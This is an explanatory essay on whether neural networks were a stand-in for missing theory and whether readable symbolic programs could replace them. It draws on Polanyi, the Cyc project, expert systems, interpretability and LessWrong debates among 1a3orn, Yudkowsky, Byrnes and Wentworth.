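# Neural networks as a bridge over missing theory, and whether symbolic systems could replace them

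## Knowledge that could be learned but not written down

Neural networks are computer programs whose behaviour depends on large collections of numbers. A training process sets these numbers, whereas in an ordinary program a programmer writes out the steps. Over the past fifteen years or so, neural networks have replaced hand-written rules in image recognition, speech transcription, translation and text generation. Nobody had managed to write adequate rules for these tasks beforehand, and nobody has since extracted a full set of rules from the networks.

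People disagree about what this means. People who hold the bridge view think researchers used networks as a brute-force substitute for theory because they knew too little about sight or language to program them directly, and that a capable enough system could later restate what training found as readable, checkable code. People who hold the world-complexity view think sight and language are complicated in themselves, so a faithful restatement would be about as hard to read as the numbers it replaced. If the bridge view is right, people may one day be able to inspect an advanced AI system line by line, but waiting for that is a mistake if the view is wrong.

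### One task, two programs

Suppose someone inks either a zero or a one on a grid of 25 squares, and a program has to tell which.

```
.###.     ..#..
#...#     ..#..
#...#     ..#..
#...#     ..#..
.###.     ..#..
```

A symbolic system is a program whose knowledge is stored as discrete expressions with assigned meanings (rules, formulas, lines of code) that a person can read and edit one by one. About a dozen lines are enough to tell a zero from a one drawn on a grid. The program starts from the blank squares on the edge of the grid and keeps spreading to blank squares directly above, below, left or right. If it fails to reach some blank square, ink surrounds that square, and the program returns "zero". Otherwise it returns "one".

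The programmer's theory is that zeros enclose a space and ones do not. The theory is good, but it fails when a pen skips. If one square is missing from the side of the ring, the spreading reaches the inside and the program outputs "one". The programmer can add a rule that tolerates small gaps, but then has to check what the new rule does to a one with a hook at the top, and so on.

A neural network is a function that layers of simple units compute, with numerical weights that come from training. The smallest possible version has a single unit. Let $x_i$ be 1 if square $i$ has ink and 0 if it is blank, and give each square a weight $w_i$. The unit adds up the weights of the inked squares and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

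$$z=\sum_{i=1}^{25} w_i x_i, \qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Read $p$ as the probability that the drawing is a zero. All the weights start at 0, so $p$ is 0.5 for every drawing and the network is useless. Training consists of showing it drawings with the right answer attached, $y=1$ for a zero and $y=0$ for a one, and scoring each output with a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The usual choice is $L=-y\ln p-(1-y)\ln(1-p)$. Gradient descent works out, for every weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step that way. For this network the calculus comes to one line:

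$$w_i \leftarrow w_i+\eta\,(y-p)\,x_i$$

Here $\eta$ sets the step size, say 0.1. We first train the network on the zero above. The output is 0.5 and should have been 1, so the weight of each of the 12 inked squares rises by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. We then train it on the one. Two of its five squares, at the top and bottom of the middle column, also belong to the zero, so the total is 0.10 and $p$ is about 0.525. It should have been 0, so the weights of all five squares fall by about 0.0525. After these two steps the network gives 0.62 for the zero and 0.46 for the one, so both are on the correct side of 0.5.

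If the pen skips and leaves out one square on the left side of the ring, the output only falls to about 0.61, and the network still classifies the drawing as a zero. But a one drawn down the left edge of the grid gives an output of 0.54, so the network classifies it as a zero too, because three of its inked squares lie where the ring was. The enclosure program gets that drawing right. More training drawings and more layers would fix the network, just as more rules would fix the program, but nobody would have to work out the network's fix.

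Larger networks feed the outputs of one layer of units into the next. A procedure called backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to calculate how to adjust each weight. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion weights.

### Tacit knowledge

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, gave the standard account of why rules can be hard to find. He wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." Most people can pick a familiar face out of a crowd, for example, but few can explain how they do it. Polanyi called such knowledge tacit.

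His other well-known example, from *Personal Knowledge* (1958), is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall steers into the fall, and for a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the turn must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists follow this rule without having heard of it, and learning it does not help them stay upright.

A physicist can explain how a cyclist balances even if the cyclist can't, and an engineer could use that explanation to build a self-balancing bicycle. In 1966, nobody had a comparable explanation of how people recognize faces. So a skill can be tacit in the person who has it even though someone else has a good theory of it, or it can be tacit because no theory exists. In this report, a domain has formal understanding when its theory is explicit enough for a programmer to write a working program from it. Polanyi's observation doesn't settle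 whether the missing theories could be found.

### Expert systems and the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

From the 1970s, programmers tried to capture specialists' knowledge by asking them for it. Engineers interview a specialist, such as a physician, and turn the answers into if–then rules. An expert system combines these rules with an inference engine, a general program that chains them together to reach conclusions. Such systems were attractive, and still are, because people can check their results. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, point out that an expert system can show its whole line of reasoning and document the source of the knowledge behind each step.

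Expert systems worked in narrow fields, but they were brittle and took a lot of labour to build. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a paper on the Cyc project, describes a program with many handcrafted rules about skin diseases that was useless outside its domain. Given a rusty car with reddish spots, such a program might well diagnose measles, because it has no rule stating that inanimate objects do not fall ill. Developers also had to interview experts to get each rule and then write it in a formal language. This step, known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck, limited how large the systems could grow.

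Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought the brittleness followed from the nature of specialties. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, Minsky (1990) argued that people name a specialty when they discover a model that works in isolation from most other concerns. The model's rules hold within the specialty, but exceptions accumulate as the domain widens, which is why robots could assemble intricate machinery in factories but could not help with housework. Minsky also thought the neural networks of the day showed few signs of becoming smart, a judgment that has held up poorly.

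### Cyc

The largest attempt to break the bottleneck by sheer effort began in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, where the computer scientist Douglas Lenat led a project to encode common sense. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, argued that brittleness and the bottleneck had the same cure. People cope with surprises by falling back on general knowledge, and they learn new things by comparing them with what they already know, so a program with enough everyday facts should be able to do both.

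Lenat's progress report *CYC* (1995) gives examples of the facts his team typed in: nobody eats while asleep, other people's noses are normally visible but their hearts are not, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Encyclopaedias leave out such facts because their readers already know them, but Lenat thought machines would need them before they could read anything. He held that no statistics about which words occur together would distinguish the senses of "pen" in "The pen is in the box" and "The box is in the pen", while a few facts about pens and boxes would make the task trivial. The plan was therefore to enter about a million axioms by hand and, from the mid-1990s, let the system gather the rest by reading and machine learning.

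Entering the facts was slow partly because the team had to work out exactly what each one meant. In 1985, when Lenat and colleagues wanted to record that grebes, a kind of water bird, have small wings, they found six different things the sentence could mean. The wings might be short in absolute terms, shorter than one would expect of an aquatic bird, or small compared with the grebe's other parts. The intended meaning was the sixth, that the ratio of wing to body is low compared with the same ratio in typical aquatic birds. Any reader of English understands this without noticing the alternatives. To save work, the enterers would find a similar entry, copy it and edit the copy, and they expected this to get easier as the number of entries grew.

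The formal language had to change as well. At first every assertion carried a numerical degree of certainty. Lenat recounts that this became unmanageable with dozens of people making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. The team switched to assertions that hold by default, and added others stating which are likelier. They also had to tie each assertion to the contexts in which it holds, because a rule that people's noses are visible and their hearts are not fails in the dark and during heart surgery. For time, space and causality, they gave up looking for one general treatment and wrote many small theories that covered the common cases.

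By Lenat's figures, a person-century of work had produced about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-entered axioms by 1995. He thought the system would soon be able to begin learning for itself. *Cyc*, Liu's 2025 obituary for the project, puts the eventual totals at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and finds no evidence that the system achieved general intelligence.

The 1995 figures come to about 10,000 axioms per person-year, and Liu's come to about 15,000, at nearly seven dollars each. These numbers are rough, and Lenat called the count of assertions a red herring, since one good general axiom can replace many particular ones. Still, if Cyc had begun to learn on its own, output per person should have risen by orders of magnitude, but it rose by half. The main obstacle was reading. One method of translating English into Cyc's language gave correct results about half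 the time in 2006, and in 2023 people were still checking every axiom by hand before it went in. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes staff preparing the system for a new customer by interviewing subject-matter experts and going through company documents, as engineers had always done when building expert systems.

It is less clear what to conclude from this failure than its size suggests. Cyc's owners kept the system closed, which *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) gives as a possible reason for its lukewarm reception elsewhere. They also never ran it on public benchmarks, so outsiders cannot say with confidence which part held it back. The record is strong evidence that people cannot type in common sense at a useful rate. It is much weaker evidence that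 common sense has no symbolic form, because every entry depended on human introspection, which is where Polanyi located the problem.

One of Lenat's premises proved false. Language models trained on text, with no starting axioms, now routinely handle sentences like the ones about pens and boxes. Lenat and Marcus accepted in 2023 that such models' abilities were often uncanny, but objected that their output is plausible without being reliably correct. They proposed combining the models with a system like Cyc.

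### Algorithm, content and theory

It is easy to talk past one another about whether anyone "understands" a neural network, because the word can apply to three separate things.

People wrote the learning algorithm and can explain what each line does. For the digit network, it is the one-line update rule above. For a large language model, it is longer but still quite readable, and a bare-bones version fits in a few hundred lines of code.

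The learned content is the weights that training produces and whatever they encode. It consists of 25 numbers in the digit example and 175 billion in GPT-3. One can learn almost nothing about GPT-3's weights by reading its training code. Similarly, one could not work out from the update rule alone which squares of the digit grid ended up with negative weights, because that depends on the drawings.

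The theory of the domain is a separate thing, an account of what makes a shape a zero, a sentence grammatical or a face familiar. The network need not contain this theory in any form. The digit network tells the two drawings apart without representing the idea of enclosure. A textbook can also contain a theory of a subject while a network trained on that subject does something unrelated to the theory.

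In these terms, Cyc was an attempt to write the content by hand, without a learning algorithm and without much theory. Deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, has an excellent learning algorithm and a great deal of content, but little theory. According to *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, an essay on AI risk, earlier researchers tried and failed to find a working theory of cognition, and most of their successors have stopped trying. The essay also offers a test for whether understanding has come back. Researchers should be able to predict a system's odd failures before seeing them, or to write small programs by hand that do parts of what trained systems do, where nobody previously knew how to write such a program. The test is demanding, and it is useful because a feeling of insight isn't enough to pass it.

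### Four grades of recoding

Recoding means restating what a trained network has learned or does as rules, formulas or programs that can run in its place. Recoding projects vary widely in difficulty, and success at one may help little with another.

1. A surrogate imitates the network's outputs. Someone runs the network on many inputs, records the answers and fits a small set of rules to the record. (Researchers have many methods for extracting such rules.) The usual measure is fidelity, the share of cases in which the surrogate and the network agree, and this is a different thing from accuracy. If a network reads 95 drawings out of 100 correctly and the surrogate agrees with it on 90, the surrogate itself could be right on anything from 85 to 95. It may also reach its answers in a completely different way.
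2. A reproduced algorithm computes the answer the way the network does. For the digit network it would run roughly: add a point for each inked square on the ring, leaving out the middle of the top and bottom, subtract a point for each inked square in the central three, and answer "zero" if the total is positive. Someone holding this program could predict the mistake with the one at the left edge before trying it. Recovering such algorithms from weights and activations (the values that units take while the network runs) is the aim of a field called mechanistic interpretability.
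3. A newly written program does the network's job by any method that works. A language model asked to tell zeros from ones could write the enclosure program. That might be the best solution available, and it would reveal nothing about how the model itself recognises a digit.
4. A whole-system rewrite turns everything the system does into code: perception, background knowledge, the choice of what to do next, and the ability to write programs. Its owners could then delete the network. Nobody has done this for any system of broad ability.

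Arguments about replacing networks tend to confuse writing new programs with rewriting a whole system. A language model that writes a good sorting routine provides evidence about newly written programs but very little about a whole-system rewrite, because the model is still a network and its skill at writing the routine is still in its weights.

### What the word "symbolic" leaves open

There are $2^{25}$, or 33,554,432, ways to ink a grid of 25 squares. A programmer could solve the digit task with a table that lists each one with its answer. The table is a symbolic system by any ordinary definition. Each line has a plain meaning, and anyone can correct a line without changing the others, but no one would call the table an explanation. The enclosure program solves the same task in a dozen lines.

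The trained network can also be written in symbolic form. Its 25 weights and its formula fit into a short piece of code, and GPT-3 can be written the same way, as a program with 175 billion constants. Exact methods also exist for converting networks into decision trees, which are nested sequences of yes-or-no questions. A symbolic system could therefore replace a neural network in a trivial sense, but people want to know whether the replacement could be short enough to read, with parts that mean something to the reader.

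The number of rules needed depends heavily on finding the right generalisation. Cyc had entries for about a thousand occupations. According to Lenat, one assertion that professions are mostly unrelated, plus a thousand rules such as "Surgeons are doctors", replaced another million rules such as "Surgeons are rarely masons". An optimist about the bridge view would hope for similar savings everywhere. Even with such savings, Cyc grew to 30 million rules. A person reading one every ten seconds, eight hours a day, every day of the year, would need more than 28 years to read them all.

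People may also be unable to predict what a system will infer even when they can read every entry in it. Early in the Cyc project, the team entered the fact that bronze is bronze whether solid or molten. Cyc then inferred that a bronze statue melted into slag was still a statue. Anyone checking the entry about bronze would have approved it. Adding that a statue has to keep its shape would have blocked the inference, but nobody had thought to do so.

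## The view that networks stood in for a missing theory

People who hold the bridge view can accept everything in the Cyc record. Entering common sense by hand was hopeless, they can say, but that shows a fault in how people looked for the rules, and the rules may exist all the same. The case for their view goes in four steps:

1. People can often say what a program should do without being able to say how it should do it.
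2. Gradient descent needs only the "what", in the form of a score for each output.
3. Training produces an algorithm, written in weights.
4. Anyone who understands an algorithm can restate it at a higher level, in a form that people can read.

If all four hold, researchers needed networks to discover the algorithms, but a finished system could run without them.

Much of this argument comes from the comments under *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, a 2023 essay by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. 1a3orn argued that networks are hard to read mainly because their subject matter is complicated, and that a more readable alternative probably does not exist. One commenter thought this nearly contradicted 1a3orn's hope for interpretability research, which assumes that a network has a simpler description at a higher level. The commenter reasoned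 that if researchers can find that description, they can also run it, and then they have the readable system that 1a3orn considered improbable.

The commenter's example was a curve detector, a group of units in an image network that responds to curved edges. Suppose a researcher works out what function the group computes, writes it in ordinary code, and replaces the units with that code. If she has understood the group correctly, the network behaves as before. She could then do the same for each remaining group until code has replaced the whole network.

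Another reader imagined that the end result might be a ChatGPT written entirely in Python. It would run a chess engine when asked to play chess, and call code that counts syllables and checks rhymes when asked for a poem. It would also contain a list of facts, including that penguins live in Antarctica. If someone changed that entry to Canada, penguins would start to appear in its poems about Canada. The reader thought people would be very slow to write such a program, and asked whether an algorithm could generate it instead.

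### Saying what without saying how

For some tasks, people can say exactly what they want. A sorting program should return the same items it received, with no item larger than the one after it. This specification is complete without describing a method.

Nobody has a specification like that for recognising a face. People have examples, which determine the answers only for the cases they include. If someone labels 10,000 of the 33,554,432 possible drawings on the digit grid, more than 33.5 million remain unlabelled. A trained network will still classify all of them, including rings with so many gaps that people would disagree about them.

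People can often say what they want a program to do, but for the tasks where networks matter most they can say it only in part. This makes it harder to check a program that replaces a network. A programmer can test a new sorting routine against its specification. If she replaces a face-recognition network, she can test the new program on labelled photographs, but for other photographs she can only compare it with the old network. Because that network makes mistakes, she has to decide which of its odd answers to keep.

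### What gradient descent has to start from

The update rule for the digit network uses the right answer, the network's output and the positions of the inked squares. It does not use enclosure. In that sense, gradient descent works without a theory of the domain. But someone has to supply a network that can represent a solution, and a way to adjust its inner units, and for a long time nobody could supply both.

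Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1957 had one layer of adjustable weights. With two inputs, it outputs "yes" when $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ is greater than some threshold $\theta$. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert pointed out that it cannot learn "exclusive or", which means answering "yes" when exactly one of the two inputs is on. The four possible inputs require

$$0\le\theta,\qquad w_1>\theta,\qquad w_2>\theta,\qquad w_1+w_2\le\theta$$

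The two middle conditions make $w_1+w_2$ greater than $2\theta$. Since $\theta$ is not negative, the sum is also greater than $\theta$. This contradicts the last condition, so no amount of training can find values that satisfy all the conditions.

A network with two inner units can answer "yes" only when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Unit A outputs 1 if $x_1+x_2>0.5$, unit B outputs 1 if $x_1+x_2>1.5$, and the final unit answers "yes" if $A-B>0.5$. But researchers did not know how to train inner units until someone thought of backpropagation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, says this took seventeen years and that he would have guessed three days at most for such simple calculus.

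Builders of networks therefore needed a theory of learning, but they could work without a theory of faces or sentences, which is all the bridge view requires here.

### Whether training produces an algorithm

The weights of the exclusive-or network are easy to put into words. Unit A detects that at least one input is on, unit B detects that both are, and the network outputs "yes" when at least one input is on but not both. The commenter who defended the bridge view thought large networks could in principle be described the same way. He saw the units as just material on which gradient descent writes programs, and compared an interpretability researcher to someone who has a program's machine code and wants to recover the source.

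This must be true in a trivial sense, since anyone can write a network out as a program with its weights as constants. The argument depends on a stronger claim, that the weights implement a procedure more compact than a list of weights, with parts a person could understand. They might instead encode an enormous number of special cases, more like the table of all possible drawings than the enclosure program. The exclusive-or network is no evidence either way, because its weights here were chosen by hand to be tidy.

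Another commenter on the essay agreed with 1a3orn that designs meant to be readable from the start were doomed, but thought the subject matter was only partly to blame. He said trained networks are also messy in their own right, citing superposition, in which the same units help to represent several unrelated things at once. Superposition makes the weights harder to read, but it also mildly supports the bridge view, because if part of the mess comes from the way networks store things, a rewrite could leave that part out.

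### Finding a form and stating it

1a3orn argued that even if researchers could one day translate a whole network into readable form, this would give almost no evidence of whether anyone could have found that form without the network.

His example was the decision tree. Many networks use units that pass on their total if it is positive and otherwise output zero. Once we know which units output zero, the network reduces to one linear formula, which multiplies each input by a number and adds up the results. We can therefore write the network as a tree that checks one unit after another and has a linear formula at the end of each branch. A tree for 20 units can have up to $2^{20}$ branches, about a million. It gives exactly the same answers as the network. But 1a3orn thought that, for many tasks, an algorithm that grows trees directly from data would be searching for this tree "until the continents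 collide and the sun cools".

In arithmetic, too, finding an answer can be harder than stating it. One multiplication confirms that 8,051 is 83 × 97, but finding those factors from 8,051 alone takes a search. For numbers hundreds of digits long, the multiplication is still quick, but nobody knows a practical way to find the factors on an ordinary computer.

Gradient descent is not always the better search method, though. Suppose someone picks a secret set of squares on the digit grid and labels each drawing by whether the number of inked squares in the set is odd or even. Any wrong guess at the set gives the right label for exactly half of all possible drawings, so a nearly correct guess scores no better than a terrible one, and gradient descent gets almost no information about how to improve. But a person who knows that the labels come from an odd-or-even rule can treat each drawing as an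 equation, and a few dozen drawings are usually enough to solve for the set with school algebra.

This example bears on the commenter's answer to 1a3orn. He said that gradient descent finds these algorithms, so the computation needed cannot be more than a training run uses, and that a designer with a theory of the domain should need much less because gradient descent is blind. The odd-or-even task shows how much computation a theory can save. But a training run only shows how much computation is enough to find good weights, and finding a readable program might take more. The comparison also leaves out the work of getting the theory, which may be most of the total.

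The commenter claimed both that people could replace networks after learning from them and that people could have skipped networks altogether, or could still do so. When 1a3orn asked whether he thought skipping them was a promising research programme, he said he basically did. 1a3orn's point about search is a serious problem for the claim that people could skip networks. If anything, it supports the claim that people could replace them later, because it explains why the networks had to come first.

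### "Blind development"

The commenter conceded that networks have one advantage, which he called "blind development". They may be necessary when people know what an algorithm should achieve but not how it should work.

1a3orn's essay had pointed out that clever animals on distant branches of the evolutionary tree all became clever by acquiring more neurons, and took this as a sign that intelligence needs huge numbers of simple connected units. The commenter replied that evolution works without understanding, so of course it would favour methods that don't require any. Another reader compared brains with legs. Wheels are a more efficient way to cover a lot of ground, but a living body has to keep its moving parts attached, so animals have legs. If these replies are right, we should expect animals to have brains made of neurons whether or not a readable intelligence is possible, so the existence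 of such brains is little evidence either way.

He also thought that software doesn't need to add a second layer of simple connected units, because computers already have a huge number of them in their transistors. This removes one argument that only networks could work, but it has no bearing on how long the software would have to be.

The failures of human programmers are harder for the bridge view to explain than what evolution produced. Programmers could think about what they were doing, and they spent decades on vision, speech and translation before networks outperformed their programs. A defender of the view has to say that programmers were nearly as blind as evolution in these subjects because they had no theory of them. That may well be true, but it also means that being able to think was not enough to give them a theory.

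1a3orn responded to "blind development" by asking whether intelligence isn't basically the ability to enter a domain blind and adapt to it. He mentioned octopuses that prank aquarium staff, ravens that solve strange puzzles and people who went to the Moon. If he is right, a generally capable system will keep encountering domains for which nobody has given it a theory. It will still require whatever made networks useful, so its owners could not delete the network once the known skills were written in code.

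I think this is the best objection in the thread to the conclusion that a finished system could work without networks, though it applies mainly to rewrites of the whole system.

A program that reads postcodes does the same job every day, so its owners could recode it without the network and lose nothing.

1a3orn's examples also differ in whether they involve an explicit theory. An octopus has no written theory of aquarium staff, but the astronauts who reached the Moon relied on equations of motion and on programs engineers had written in advance, and the first crewed landing attempt succeeded. So one way to deal with an unfamiliar domain is to build an explicit theory of it, as the bridge view recommends. But the engineers and physicists built that theory with their brains, and nobody has a readable account of how their brains did it. A rewrite of the whole system would need such an account,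 because it would have to include the ability to form new theories.

### A slower route without networks

A third commenter defended symbolic methods. He expected that people who tried to build high-level representations directly would eventually succeed, but mainly in a world that had abandoned or banned networks, because where both approaches exist, networks produce results sooner and everyone switches to them. He agreed that decision trees were too crude to learn anything complex in a reasonable time, but denied that this was true of symbolic methods in general, citing the respectable results of hand-coded chess evaluation before networks replaced it.

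This position is hard to test. If symbolic research stalls, its defender can say that the talent and money went elsewhere. That could be true, and it would mean that the failure of symbolic AI since about 2012 is weaker evidence than it looks, but also that there is little evidence for the slower route.

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who has written about neural networks, discusses *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton describes a pattern in the history of AI that counts against this view. According to Sutton, researchers build human knowledge into their systems, which helps for a while, but then progress plateaus. The breakthrough comes later from the opposite approach, scaling up computation through search and learning. If Sutton is right, more decades of symbolic work might have brought more plateaus. But his pattern concerns which method performs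 best as computers get faster. It does not cover people who let the learning method succeed first and then write down what it learned. Symbolic programs also use search, so his lesson is not simply that networks outperform symbolic systems.

Minsky doubted for a different reason that the slower route would lead to a single theory. In *Logical vs. Analogical* he blamed the limits of the machines of his day largely on the search for unified theories, and said there is no one best way to represent knowledge or solve problems. He thought purely numerical networks were bad at reasoning and purely symbolic systems had other defects. If he was right, people in 1990 were missing a large number of partial theories and a way to make them work together. The bridge view is compatible with this, but the readable system that replaced the networks would then be a big, untidy program.

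### Explicit models as investments

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend), offers an argument for why people might rely on networks for years even if they could get a theory with more work. He distinguishes black-box methods, which adjust a system until it performs well, from "gears-level" models, which describe its internal parts and how they affect each other. A gears-level model takes more work to build, but people can reuse it when conditions change, so he thinks of it as a capital investment.

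One of his examples is an experiment in which groups of people adjusted the weights on a wheel to make it roll down a ramp as fast as possible. They often found the best settings, but their predictions of how other settings would do hardly improved with practice. With a different ramp they might have had to start again, whereas someone who had worked out the physics could have put the new numbers into the same equations.

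A reader suggested an even simpler case, the prime numbers 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. One program recognises them by looking them up in a list. Another checks whether a number has any divisors other than 1 and itself. Both programs are correct up to 20, but only the second can recognise larger primes such as 23.

If a theory costs $C$ to build and saves $s$ each time the problem changes, it pays for itself after $C/s$ changes. A company that has to show results in six months will rarely see that many changes, so it will tune and retrain a network instead. The bridge view can therefore partly explain why nobody has extracted a full set of rules from the networks, because for most purposes it has been cheaper to train another one. The explanation is only partial because interpretability researchers do want the rules, and have worked on large models for years without getting close to a full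 set.

Wentworth also thinks the two methods help each other. If evolution has solved a problem, people can study its solution and build an explicit model from it. Circuit designers do the reverse, starting with a design they understand and using an optimiser to improve it. Manioc, a root that contains cyanide, is an example of theory coming after practice. Traditional cooks could make it safe long before anyone could explain how their methods worked. Once scientists had identified the cyanide, they could test a new recipe, check a single dish or breed safer plants, none of which was possible with the traditional methods alone.

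The manioc case is a small example of what the bridge view describes, but it was an easy one. The missing theory involved only one poison, cyanide, which chemists already knew about from elsewhere. Someone who studies a language model has to recover an unknown number of things, many of which no science has described.

### Yudkowsky on neural networks

Yudkowsky spent years arguing that people should understand an intelligent system before they build it, so both sides cite his past statements about networks. In the mailing-list message *Classical AI vs. connectionism*, Yudkowsky (1998) defined classical AI as the idea that computers work by manipulating symbols that carry meaning, and connectionism as the idea that nobody can explicitly program intelligence. The bridge view fits neither definition very well, since its supporters think people can program intelligence explicitly once networks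 have shown them how.

Yudkowsky's best-known statement is the essay *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, which MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Logical or Connectionist AI?* dates to 17 November 2008. He argued that logic and neural networks were two designs among many, and that the failure of one was no reason to believe in the other. He wrote that networks had also failed to produce real AI for thirty years, though he drew no conclusion from that alone. He had no hope for traditional symbolic AI either, even on a computer the size of the Moon.

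He even called networks easier to analyse than the logic programs of the time. A program might contain the expression Human(Socrates), but "human" meant something only to the person who typed it, and most of the thinking had happened in that person's head. A network at least did its work on the chip, where someone could inspect it. This matters for recoding a network, because a program full of sensible English labels can look much more understandable than it is.

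Readers still disagree about how wrong he was. His defenders say he was attacking the bad argument that a machine will be intelligent because it resembles a brain in one respect. His critics point to his remark in the comments, "I'm no fan of neurons", and to his mockery of people who thought networks were the next big thing. The critics seem right about his expectations, although the essay never predicts outright that networks would fail. One forum member remembers him saying around 2015 or 2016 that deep learning was not the royal road to general AI, but could not find the post.

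By 2023 he had changed his mind about what networks could do. In a TED talk he described modern AI systems as "giant, inscrutable matrices of floating point numbers" and said that something smarter than humanity might be no more than two large breakthroughs away. On Lex Fridman's podcast that year, he said that OpenAI's GPT-4 had advanced further than he had expected this kind of system to go, and agreed that his intuition had been wrong. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, treats systems that people grow by training, without understanding them, as the main danger.

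So he stopped expecting networks to stall without a theory, but he still wanted one. His mistake supports the claim that gradient descent can get very far on a score alone, but it isn't evidence about whether people can later restate what gradient descent found.

In 2025, LessWrong members discussed what Yudkowsky would have wanted in place of the matrices. One commenter said that before 2022 he had seemed to share the false hope of Cyc's creators, who wanted to encode knowledge as definitions and rules. Others did not think he had wanted programmers to type in facts such as "tires are usually black". Several took him to mean a program that learns such facts for itself but stores them in a format its designers understand, so that they could inspect any one of a billion concepts and know what kind of thing it was. Such a program would leave much less to recode afterwards. So far nobody has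 built one with a range close to that of a large language model.

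## The view that the complexity lies in the world

People who hold the world-complexity view doubt that a better format would help much. A program that predicts ordinary writing needs information about tires, penguins, tax forms and jealousy. They think the program will be hard to read wherever it stores this information, because there is so much of it and most of it doesn't follow from anything simpler.

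### Models with the same score

In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, 1a3orn imagined a completely different kind of model, trained on all human text, that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does. He thought it would obviously be no simpler, and predicted that any such model would be very hard to interpret at first.

His measure of "as well" was perplexity. A language model goes through a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives every possible next token a probability. If $p_t$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came at position $t$, then over $N$ tokens

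$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p_t\right)$$

A model that always spread its bets evenly over four tokens, one of them right, would have a perplexity of 4. Lower is better.

Take the sentence "Once she had washed off the mud, the tire was black." A model that knows nothing about tires might give "black" a probability of 0.005, and a model that knows their usual colour might give it 0.5. That one word improves the second model's sum by ln 100, or about 4.6. Human writing contains a vast number of places like this, and they reward many different pieces of knowledge. So a model with a low perplexity must contain a great deal of knowledge, whether in weights, rules or Python. (Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, proved a related theorem in 2006, that powerful predictors must themselves be complex.)

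One commenter on *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* objected that, among all possible models, there is very likely a simpler one that predicts as well as GPT-4. That is hard to deny, since nobody claims that training finds the simplest model. But someone would still have to find it, and it could be much simpler than GPT-4 and still be enormous. Another commenter suggested that the subject matter sets a minimum level of difficulty. Better designs can bring a network closer to that minimum, but a design too simple to represent the subject will predict badly. This view is easier to defend than 1a3orn's because it allows some of the difficulty to come from the networks. Nobody knows what the minimum is, or how far above it today's networks are.

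The argument from perplexity is also more about how much a model must contain than about how hard each part is to read. Nobody can read everything in a national library, but anyone can look up tires there and find the mistake in an entry. To show that a large model must be unreadable, one also has to show that its parts can't be separated, or that nobody can tell what they stand for.

1a3orn thought the known alternatives to matrices were worse. Brain-like networks, whose units fire at different times, would be harder to follow than networks whose units compute in step. Storing the weights in physical artificial neurons could make even reading the strength of one connection very laborious.

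1a3orn also compared people who call matrices inscrutable to an astronomer in 1600 who despairs over Tycho Brahe's huge tables of observations. Kepler found his laws of planetary motion in those tables, so the mystery had been in the astronomers' minds and not in the sky. A commenter replied that Tycho's numbers measured something governed by simple laws, whereas a network's weights are one of many ways to build a thing. The story is also an odd one for 1a3orn to tell, because Kepler replaced a mass of numbers with three short laws, which fits the bridge view well.

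### "Tires are usually black"

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, posed the problem as a dilemma in 2025. If people wrote the source code for an AI system of human-level ability, would that code contain facts about the world, such as "tires are usually black"?

Byrnes argued that if a symbolic system does replace neural networks, its code will be longer and more complicated than any program ever written, and basically inscrutable. Even a simple rule such as "tires are black" has exceptions, because there are many kinds of tire, some of them are not black, and black ones stop looking black when they get muddy. Every other ordinary object has its own exceptions, and Cyc's 30 million rules did not come near to covering them.

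If the code leaves such facts out, it must define a learning algorithm that finds them. That algorithm might be short and clear, but so was the one that trained GPT-3, and people who call GPT-3 inscrutable are talking about its weights.

Byrnes also considered smaller changes, such as replacing the 175 billion numbers with 175 billion arrows in a diagram of causes and effects whose nodes have no names. A line stating that node 484280985 connects to node 687664334 with weight 0.034 would be no easier to understand. Another change was to have only 175,000 numbers. An average adult knows about 20,000 words, so this would leave fewer than nine numbers per word to cover everything the person knows about the thing it names.

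The dilemma is a strong argument against writing a readable mind from scratch. It is weaker against people who want to recode a network after training, because they accept that a learner has to find the facts first. Their code would still be very long, as Byrnes would point out, but if a machine writes it, a person who wants to know about tires only has to read the code about tires. Whether this would be enough depends on how much the rest of the program affects that part. The molten statue in Cyc shows the risk, because the entry about bronze looked fine on its own.

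### Symbols without labels

So far the argument has assumed that a person who finds the entry on tires will recognise it. Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, questioned this. His example was a diagram in the style of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal reasoning:

```
season    -> sprinkler, rain
sprinkler -> wet
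rain      -> wet
wet       -> slippery
```

The season affects whether the sprinkler runs and whether it rains, either of these can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. With a probability attached to each possibility, a program can work out how likely it is to have rained, given that the sidewalk is slippery. The program would make exactly the same calculation from this version:

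```
G1 -> G2, G3
G2 -> G4
G3 -> G4
G4 -> G5
```

The same structure could describe Wentworth's sleep. The season affects the temperature of his room and how much he exercises, both affect how well he sleeps, and his sleep affects how much he gets done the next day. Readers need the words to know which situation the model describes, but the mathematics doesn't depend on them.

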